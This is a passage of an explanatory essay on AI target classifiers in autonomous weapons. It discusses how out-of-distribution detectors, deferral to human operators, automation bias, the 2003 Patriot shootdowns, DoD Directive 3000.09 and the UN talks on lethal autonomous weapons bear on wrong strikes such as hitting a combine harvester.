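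Kuntz distinguishes *accuracy*, whether an algorithm identifies enemy tanks and only enemy tanks in a particular battle, from *robustness*, whether an algorithm that worked before will work in a future operation that nobody has yet fully specified. Soldiers in the field need accuracy, while leaders who approve an operation need robustness because they have to judge in advance whether the operation will achieve its aim and comply with the law of war. She concludes that the military should not use algorithms to identify targets for a firing network until it has tools to assess both.

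In one of Kuntz's examples, engineers train an algorithm on photographs of Russian winter exercises, when the trees are bare. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are better camouflaged. She expects accuracy to fall, possibly so far that the algorithm is no help. If testers had checked the algorithm and its detector only on other photographs from the same exercises, both could have passed easily.

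Hodge and colleagues describe a process that could narrow this gap. Testers probe the model's limits before deployment and send it back for more data or revised requirements if it fails. Once the model is in use, monitors check whether the design assumptions still hold. An update plan sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its importance and how to fix the cause. The developers maintain the safety case for as long as the system is in service. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives a reason for such monitoring: a model's performance can degrade after deployment, a problem that governance models for rule-based weapons did not have to deal with.

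Kuntz proposes similar measures, taken from businesses that have used AI for years. These businesses measure how far new inputs differ from the training data and replace the oldest data on a schedule. She also suggests equipping combat units to collect new data and retrain an algorithm themselves when conditions change quickly. Retraining could restore accuracy, but the unit would then be using a classifier and detector that nobody had independently tested.

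Monitoring can show which objects actually turn up, whereas testers can only guess beforehand. If a force flew the sensor without a warhead over an area, and analysts checked 300 randomly chosen images that the detector had accepted, they would expect to find six or seven unfamiliar objects in the desert and 28 or 29 in farmland. Checking only flagged images would reveal needless alarms but none of the misses. Even a random sample can leave out rare objects. If a type makes up one in every 1,000 accepted objects, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none.

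An easier check is to watch how often the detector flags an object. The rate rises from 7.8% in the desert to 16% in farmland, so a sudden rise may show that conditions have changed. But if the 200 unfamiliar objects in farmland looked so much like tanks that the detector missed 90% of them, it would flag only 60 of the 1,000 objects, fewer than in the desert, while accepting 180 unfamiliar ones. Someone watching the flag rate would then think that farmland was more familiar to the detector than the desert.

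Monitoring is also harder with weapons than with most civilian systems. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so its images survive only if it transmits them first. Someone then has to work out what the munition hit, possibly from wreckage in enemy territory.

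## Whether a human can take over when the classifier abstains

After a detector flags an object as unfamiliar, the weapon has to hold fire or pass the decision to a person. Holding fire is good only where it is safe. Passing the decision on helps only if the person can decide in time and is more likely than the classifier to be right. These conditions depend more on the weapon and its crew than on the detector.

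### What it costs to hold fire

A loitering munition searching for tanks can usually hold fire, since the worst likely outcome is that one tank gets away. Meanwhile, it can keep circling, view the object from another side and send an image to its operator. Some munitions reportedly need a person's approval for every strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the head of Anduril, an American arms company, said that its Altius drones identify a potential target and an operator decides whether to engage or abort.

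Missile defence is different, because if the system holds fire, the missile lands. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. According to the slides, failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while launching by mistake could bring down a friendly aircraft and kill fewer than ten people.

Suppose that holding fire kills 1,000 people if the object is a missile, that firing kills 10 if it isn't, and that p is the probability that it is a missile. The expected number of deaths is then 1,000p from holding fire and 10(1 − p) from firing. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever p is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the missile would kill only 20 people, the threshold rises to 10/30, or one third. A detector that reports "unfamiliar" doesn't supply p, so the crew still has to judge how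 likely the object is to be a missile.

A drone without a radio link can't hand the decision to a human. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. These claims come from Russia's opponent in the war and are hard for outsiders to check.

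If the classifier on such a drone abstains, the drone can only look for another target or end its flight without striking. Abstaining early in the flight loses little because another target may turn up, but abstaining when the battery is nearly empty wastes the drone. A designer who considered only military losses would therefore loosen the threshold for striking as the flight went on, even though hitting a harvester does the same harm at any point in the flight.

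Some weapons lose their link partway through an attack. If the connection failed, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target that an operator had already selected. The operator had made the decision but could no longer correct it if the target turned out to be something else.

### Learning when to pass a case on

Chow's rule, in its simple form, gives abstaining a fixed penalty. When a person takes over, the penalty depends on how often that person is right, which varies from image to image. *Learning to defer* takes this into account when training the classifier. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the idea to Madras and colleagues, whose *Predict Responsibly* first appeared as a preprint in 2017. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes how to use samples of an expert's decisions to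 train a classifier and a "rejector", which decides whether to pass a case to the expert.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) formalises the problem by treating deferral as one more label, so a classifier with ten vehicle types has eleven possible outputs. In a simple version, a wrong label incurs a loss of 1, and deferring incurs a loss of 1 if the expert is wrong, plus a penalty β for consulting the expert. If p is the probability that the classifier's label is right and h is the probability that the expert's would be, labelling has an expected loss of 1 − p and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − h + β. The system should therefore defer when p is less than h − β.

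The figures in this table are invented, with β set at 0.05.

| Image | Classifier's estimate of p | h | h − β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a tank | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Label |
| Tank partly hidden by trees | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Defer |
| Badly blurred vehicle | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Label |
| Combine harvester | 0.936 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Label ("tank") |

For the blurred vehicle, the system uses a label with a 40% chance of being wrong, because the person would do worse. That may be reasonable when somebody has to choose a label, but a weapon can also hold fire. If designers add that option with a loss of 0.20, it is better than labelling, which has an expected loss of 0.40, or deferring, at 0.50.

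Adding the option to hold fire doesn't help with the harvester. The operator would have recognised it 95 times in 100 but never sees it, because the classifier overestimates p and so doesn't defer. Unless a separate detector can override the classifier, deferral depends on the same confidence estimate that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

The value of h is also uncertain for unfamiliar objects. The rejector learns how good the expert is from the expert's decisions about the training images. If those images contain no harvesters, its estimate for harvesters is a guess. A ministry could show operators images of machines missing from the class list and record their answers, but this would only measure how well operators recognise the machines it had thought to include, when they are rested and have time to look.

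### Does the operator know more than the classifier?

An operator who has seen harvesters on farms can recognise one in a sharp photograph, even if the classifier's training data contained none. But few people have seen a harvester on radar, and an analyst who learned to read radar images from the same ten vehicles as the classifier may not recognise one either. If an image is too blurred to show what an object is, a person may be guessing too.

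Deferral is therefore most useful when the image contains enough detail but the classifier has not learned to interpret it. With a poor image, the operator needs another source of information, such as a second drone, a map of nearby farms or a call to a unit on the ground. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a system should report how uncertain its output is and why, so that the operator can decide at once or look for more evidence. They support this with a theoretical example about choosing a safe route through a city, not with a test on people.

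The explanation must also be quick to understand. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, analyse a hypothetical system that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. If controllers can't understand its advice in the time they have, they may start to ignore all of it, or follow it without understanding it. One cause they identify is data at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. They suggest warning the controller when the system nears that edge, but concede that this could be hard to detect.

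### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its failures in 2003 show how trained crews responded to wrong classifications that came without a warning. They are not evidence about neural networks, because Patriot then classified targets by pre-programmed rules, not machine learning.

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* reports that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence, and that one contributing factor was a failure of the Tornado's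 identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had appeared to the aircrew to be working normally.

The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the classification rules were very broad because they had to cover missiles from around the world. A symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, which destroyed the Tornado three minutes after the classification. The crew saw the system's conclusion rather than a picture of an aircraft, so it had little basis for disagreeing.

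Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, describes the next accident in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was lost, units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look and make the final decision to fire. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, without realising that this was the final decision to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode, and one launched an interceptor. With no missile to find, it hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

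Patriot made 11 engagements in that campaign. Nine appear to have destroyed Iraqi missiles, according to an official review described in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The other two hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

That review, by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. But a greater formal role might have changed little, because in some of the incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They blame Army guidance that made automatic engagement the default and training that stressed rote drills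 over judgement. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the crews' skill at tracking everything else in the sky.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission before every launch. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. If a human's answer takes longer than the missile's flight, deferring to the human has the same result as holding fire.

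### When the crew overrules a correct system

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships, but the Navy relies more on its sailors. Kahn and colleagues write that several trained people help identify a radar track, and that they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the identification equipment might be faulty.

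In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped, because the crew misread correct information.

Comparing the two services shows that human control can fail in both directions, and that a ministry can't assume a decision passed to a human will be a better one. The comparison includes too few disasters to establish which approach makes fewer errors.

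### How people respond to advice about targets

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, is easier to measure in experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

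People who knew a little about AI relied on the AI's advice most. They had an estimated 25% chance of changing an answer after receiving it, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most.

The researchers also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answers about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still being tested. Those with low practice scores, who most needed help, changed their answers at about the same rate whichever description they saw.

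In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. The public's figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

On pictures clear enough for participants to check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The totals used for these percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the rates estimated by the study's statistical model are 8.3% and 18.2%. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful as a measure of distrust because it is based on roughly as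 many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it may include people who had already given the right answer.

These results are only indirect evidence on whether showing uncertainty improves decisions. A detector's score changes from image to image, but the description of testing applied to the adviser as a whole. The advice was also right or wrong at random, so paying attention to the description couldn't make anyone more accurate.

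The analysis of wrong advice also left out the harder pictures, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. Those pictures are the closest to the images that a classifier would refer to a human. The experiment could not measure errors of omission either, in which people fail to act because a system raised no alarm. People are prone to that kind of mistake when a classifier doesn't flag its error.

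### Confident errors get the least scrutiny

An operator with limited time will check the flagged cases most closely. The errors that the detector missed are reported with high confidence and no flag, so they get the least attention.

A better classifier can make this worse. The West Point study cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Israelsen and colleagues give a related reason for misplaced trust. People are good at inferring what another person can do from watching them work, but this ability doesn't carry over to machines. An operator who has seen a classifier identify 200 tanks correctly may assume it would also identify a harvester correctly.

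Boredom adds to the problem. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect such sustained vigilance of anyone. An opinion article in Military Times, *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), goes further and calls it a design failure to give a person no job except approving a machine's actions.

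As an invented example, suppose a classifier labels 100 unfamiliar objects as tanks. Without a detector, an operator checks every label and catches 70% of the errors. With a detector that flags 60 of the 100, the operator catches 90% of the flagged errors. The total number of errors caught then depends mainly on whether, and how well, the operator checks the other 40.

| Arrangement | Flagged errors missed | Unflagged errors missed | Total missed |
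|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, operator checks everything | – | 30 | 30 |
| Detector, operator checks unflagged labels as carefully as before (catches 70%) | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Detector, operator relaxes when there is no flag (catches 20%) | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Detector, operator sees only flagged cases | 6 | 40 | 46 |

In this example, adding the detector increases wrong strikes if the operator relaxes enough to catch fewer than 40% of unflagged errors. The last arrangement misses the most errors, but it takes far less of the operator's time and still prevents more than half of the errors the weapon would make with neither detector nor operator. To find out which row describes a real crew, a ministry would have to test people and the detector together on cases that include unflagged errors.

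### Training, displays and more time

The cadets' results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI, but people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways.

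The Army's experience is more mixed. Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions and trained crews on incidents like the shootdowns. Crews also learned to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. But the length of training hardly changed. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, particularly during unscripted events, which are the situations most like an unfamiliar input. He still thinks armies can use highly automated weapons prudently if crews study difficult cases to learn when to trust them.

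Displays could help by making people think before they see the machine's answer. In both aircraft experiments, participants made their own identification first. An operator cannot do this if the weapon shows the label at once, so the experiments may understate automation bias in practice. Designers could hide the label until the operator has named the object, which would add a few seconds. The West Point study cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify outputs independently.

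Adding warnings is less promising. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts. Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 and made the alerts more prominent, but regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues, who use the case in their study of automation bias, say it isn't yet clear how well the changes work.

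An operator would also lose trust in a flag that keeps changing. As a drone approaches a vehicle, the detector's score may hover around the threshold, making the flag appear and disappear. Engineers can prevent this with *hysteresis*, which uses two thresholds. The system might raise the flag when the score reaches 0.30 and clear it only when the score falls below 0.20. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which could reveal someone who approves every unflagged label without looking.

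The evidence for slowing engagements down is mostly indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aircraft, so the result doesn't show how much extra time alone would help. With a loitering munition, one more circuit may give the operator enough time for a second look and a considered answer.

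Missile defence seldom allows that delay. Hawley accepts that a system facing many missiles at once needs a high level of automation, because operators could not approve each shot in time. The crew can still decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and which kinds of target it may engage. If a drone flies without a communications link, people have to make all their decisions before launch, including where it may search, for how long, and how unfamiliar an object must look before the drone leaves it alone.

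## Whether a warning signal satisfies the rules on predictable weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". This is much like requiring a classifier to abstain or defer to a person. The directive is departmental policy, not law, and binds only the US military.

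### A rule that assumes the weapon can tell

A weapon can follow this rule only if a system on board, or a person in contact with the weapon, detects that a constraint no longer holds. This is much easier to detect for some constraints than for others.

| Constraint | What checks it | When the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A clock | Rarely |
| Search area | A navigation system | When an opponent jams or misleads it |
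| Viewing angle | A comparison with the angles in the training images | When developers kept poor records of those images |
| Weather and lighting | Other sensors, or an OOD detector | When the change is of a kind nobody tested |
| Permitted type of target | The classifier's label | When an unfamiliar object gets a permitted label |

A combine harvester that the classifier labels as a tank can pass all five checks. A strike on it would be an *unintended engagement*, which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But the weapon would have no signal to terminate the engagement. An OOD detector could provide one, though only for the objects it flags.

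It is also debatable whether an unfamiliar object breaches the constraints, because the paragraph is about time, place and conditions, and the harvester may be standing inside the permitted area in clear weather. Another paragraph, which fits the harvester better, requires senior officials to verify before formal development that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". But it does not specify what the weapon should do when it meets a non-target. A commander could address this by making familiarity an operational constraint, so that the weapon may engage only objects whose detector score is below a stated threshold. The duty to terminate or ask would then apply to every object the detector flagged, but not to those it missed.

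### How much confidence is enough

The 2012 version of the directive was worded more strictly. Testing and training then had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls the new wording "a softer requirement".

The softer wording is also more realistic for unfamiliar inputs. No detector works on every kind of unfamiliar data, so a developer who had to ensure that a neural network would always stop in time could not honestly sign off on any weapon used in an open area. A measured miss rate can provide some confidence, but someone must decide how much is sufficient. The directive sets no figure, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for establishing "minimum thresholds of risk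 and reliability", which Scharre expects will help settle how safe a weapon must be to win approval. Those thresholds could sensibly include a maximum miss rate for OOD detectors, though it would mean little unless it also specified which unfamiliar objects testers must use.

In the directive's glossary, the U.S. Department of Defense lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, so a developer can't excuse a strike on a harvester by saying the classifier worked as built. However, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". In the earlier desert example, tightening the threshold from 95% to 80% prevented about three wrong tank labels but missed six more real tanks. Either setting could comply, depending on what officials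 consider acceptable.

The best-known phrase in the directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more specific. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations described the definition in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. It also depends on the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. Officials might therefore require less supervision of a weapon whose detector flags most unfamiliar objects, or more supervision because tests had shown which ones the detector misses.

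### Checks before and after fielding

The directive also requires officials to verify, before fielding, that there are arrangements independent of the weapon for detecting and dealing with any change in its surroundings, "data inputs" or use that might make it fail. Unfamiliar inputs are changed data inputs, so this is the closest the directive comes to describing OOD detection. But an organisation does this monitoring over weeks or months. It may discover that a valley has filled up with machines the classifier doesn't know, and it can then stop using the weapon there. The monitoring won't stop a munition already in flight. An onboard detector could supply its flags to the monitoring, though the flag rate can fall when unfamiliar objects look very much like targets.

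Another safeguard is re-approval, which Scharre calls a particularly consequential addition. If the algorithms, intended environments or intended targets of an approved weapon change substantially, it needs a new senior review before development and again before fielding. An army that planned to move its weapon from desert to farmland would probably need this review, so officials would have to notice the new conditions even if the classifier couldn't. But the rule only covers planned changes, so early snow, or refugees arriving in unfamiliar vehicles, would not trigger a review.

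Before a system is fielded, the directive requires tests to show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour observed or discovered during operations. People are least likely to observe errors that the system didn't flag, particularly when the munition has destroyed itself and its images. The directive also requires tests after later changes to the system, to confirm that they haven't degraded "critical safety features". It doesn't settle whether an OOD detector is one of these features. If it is, testers have to measure its miss rate again after every retraining.

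Some weapons can skip the senior review, but not the general requirements. They include operator-supervised systems that engage equipment, not people, to defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in large numbers. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised system as one designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator can intervene in a failure only after recognising it, and a confident wrong label looks the same as a correct one. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a supervised system and very little basis for doubting it.

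The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target. Such a weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and a model of tank does not count as a specific group. A munition sent to find any T-72 is therefore autonomous under the directive, but one sent against a particular formation of tanks may not be. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If it may, the operator's selection no longer identifies the individual vehicles. The drones would have to rely largely on the classifier's label, even though farm machinery may be parked under the same trees. The article is about the chain of human judgement, but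 the case also shows how a weapon could depend on its OOD detector without having gone through the review for autonomous weapons.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

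The update has to accommodate the memorandum's requirement that military AI be both reliable and robust. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". A detector that makes a weapon hold fire in unexpected snow doesn't maintain performance in the ordinary sense, because the weapon stops finding tanks. It may maintain performance in another sense if the share of wrong strikes stays as low in snow as it was in clear weather. In the language of selective classification, coverage would fall while selective risk stayed the same. If the Pentagon adopts the first sense, developers would gain little from a classifier that abstains and would have a reason to make it answer more often.

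The memorandum also requires *controllability*, the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". Flags help with this when they arrive before a strike. When the system makes an error without flagging it, the only corrective action left is to change the system before its next mission.

The memorandum's stated aims include rigorous testing, but also removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after it came out, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary about the risk of an update that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He was worried mainly about strikes on friendly forces and civilians, including strikes that an adversary provokes by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. The concern about testing applies to OOD detectors because their miss rates are meaningful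 only for objects testers have collected images of, and collecting images of farm machines, wrecks and civilian trucks with a military sensor takes time.

### What a flag changes under existing law

Several rules in the laws of war bear on what happens when a classifier is unsure, though none mentions classifiers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, bans attacks that use a means of combat "the effects of which cannot be limited" as the treaty requires. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts the core ban on indiscriminate attacks.

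A flag matters under these rules because it shows that the classifier has failed to verify what an object is. It doesn't make it apparent that the object is civilian, since an unfamiliar object may be a new kind of tank. But an operator who saw the flag and attacked without checking further would find it hard to argue that verification had gone as far as was feasible. The same applies to a designer whose weapon attacks regardless of its own flags.

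The absence of a flag has much weaker consequences. If a commander knows from tests that the detector misses 40% of unfamiliar objects, the commander can't reasonably treat the absence of a flag as proof that an object is familiar, let alone that it is a tank. And if the weapon attacks a harvester without raising a flag, the mistake has not become apparent to anybody, so the duty to cancel does not arise. The harvester driver's protection then depends on what people did before launch, such as surveying the area, choosing the time and deciding whether to use this weapon there.

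The treaty also has a rule for doubt about objects, but it fits this problem poorly. An attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action must presume that it isn't. This presumption covers doubt about how people are using an object the attacker has already recognised, but with a harvester on a coarse radar image, the doubt is about what the object is.

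Detectors may eventually become a legal expectation because of the word "feasible", which states generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances. Some detection scores need almost no extra computation and no change to the classifier, so a ministry that left one out would need a reason. It might have a good one if tests with the weapon's own sensor showed that the score was no better than guessing. Leaving out an available and useful score because its flags slowed the weapon down would be much harder to defend.

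### Limiting effects and anticipating them

Existing law concerns whether an attacker can limit a weapon's effects. Negotiators in international talks have also discussed whether users must be able to anticipate those effects. A detector contributes differently to limiting effects than to anticipating them.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "identify" covers what a target classifier does. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC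 had already welcomed the draft report for reflecting areas on which states had begun to converge.

In November 2026, the convention's Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, the legal news site Jurist reported. Instead, it gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

A small attack in the earlier desert and farmland examples shows the difference between limiting effects and anticipating them. Suppose a commander launches three munitions, and each strikes a different object picked at random from those the system accepts as tanks. In both places the system accepts 38 real tanks, and the classifier calls a quarter of the accepted unfamiliar objects tanks.

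| Place and detector | Wrong share of objects accepted as tanks | Chance of at least one wrong strike | Most wrong strikes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, detector misses 40% | 12% | 32% | 3 |
| Farmland, detector misses 40% | 34% | 73% | 3 |
| Farmland, detector misses 90% | 54% | 91% | 3 |

The last column doesn't depend on the detector. Three munitions can make at most three wrong strikes, however badly the classifier performs, and a small search area limits which objects they can reach. Anyone who reads the law as requiring only that users keep effects within bounds can therefore rely mostly on limiting the number of munitions, the search area and the time. A good detector reduces the expected harm within those bounds.

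To anticipate the effects of an attack, a commander has to estimate the figure in the third column, which depends heavily on the detector's miss rate. If tests gave a miss rate of 40%, but the machines in this valley look so much like tanks that the detector misses 90% of them, the commander will expect about 75% of attacks to be wrong strikes when the true figure is about 90%. Without any detector it would be about 92%, so the detector has made almost no difference, and the commander cannot tell this from the flags.

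Supporters of detection can answer that the law has never required certainty about individual strikes. Gunners don't know where each shell will land, so they use how widely shells scatter to decide whether a target is too close to a village. On this view, a commander who knows that about one strike in eight will be wrong has anticipated the weapon's effects, even without knowing which strike it will be, and may well conclude that the attack would be unlawful. A detector with a known miss rate makes this reasoning possible and also prevents some of the wrong strikes.

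The comparison with artillery is only partly fair, because a detector's miss rate depends on which unfamiliar objects turn up. Shells scatter in war much as they do on a test range, since the physics is the same and gunners can correct for wind, but a test on buses gives no reliable figure for harvesters. A commander also has to foresee more than the number of wrong strikes. The law requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the three objects might be wrecks or ambulances. That weighing is very difficult when the objects are missing from both the class list and the test set.

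The artillery argument therefore holds where people have recently surveyed the area and tested the detector on what they found, but not where the miss rate comes from a general collection of images. In the second case, a rule about anticipating effects would exclude the weapon even if its detector had done well in tests.

### What the ICRC wants, and what its critics answer

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to place strict limits on the rest. Under this reasoning, a detector is unlikely to make an unpredictable weapon acceptable, because users need to understand the effects before launch and the detector flags an unfamiliar object only when the weapon encounters it. But a detector might affect which weapons fall under the ban. If a weapon reliably held fire on everything unfamiliar,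 its users could predict that it would strike only familiar objects. Present detectors are far from this reliable when an unfamiliar object resembles the vehicles the classifier was trained on.

For a future treaty, the ICRC (2026) also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks. This rule would remove some of the hardest cases for a classifier. A pickup truck, for example, becomes a military objective only through how someone uses it, so it can look identical to a civilian one. No OOD detector could separate the two, since neither is unfamiliar. The harvester problem would remain, because a weapon limited to tanks still relies on the label "tank", but it would be smaller if the permitted targets looked unlike anything civilian through the weapon's sensor.

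Some governments think existing law is enough. Jurist reported that at the Review Conference Russia contended that humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. There is a reasonable argument for this position. The ban on attacks whose effects cannot be limited applies to any technology, so a force that can't limit what its classifier does may not use it, whatever detector the classifier has. States must also review new weapons for legality, and reviewers can conclude that a weapon is lawful in a desert but not in a farming valley. A treaty that specified detection methods would go out of date quickly because the ranking of those methods changes often.

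Most participating governments disagreed and held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Jurist cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which found that 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The problem of unfamiliar inputs partly supports their case. The duty to verify a target assumes that somebody looks at it. When an autonomous weapon picks the target after launch, people can verify only the area and the target profile, and existing law has no agreed standard for how well the machine must verify the target itself. A ministry that reviews its own weapon chooses the unfamiliar objects for the test, decides which miss rate is acceptable and seldom publishes either.

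National policy can fill in some of that detail, as the US directive does with its rules on monitoring and re-approval. A government can also rewrite a policy much faster than states can amend a treaty. The experts drafting an instrument in 2027 and 2028 may have to choose between a general requirement of predictability and more specific duties, such as surveying an area before use, testing the detector on what the survey finds, and keeping the weapon out of areas where nobody has done this. A state could claim to meet a general requirement by citing its detector's score on any test it chose. Specific duties would let other states ask more definite questions, though compliance would be hard to verify during a war.
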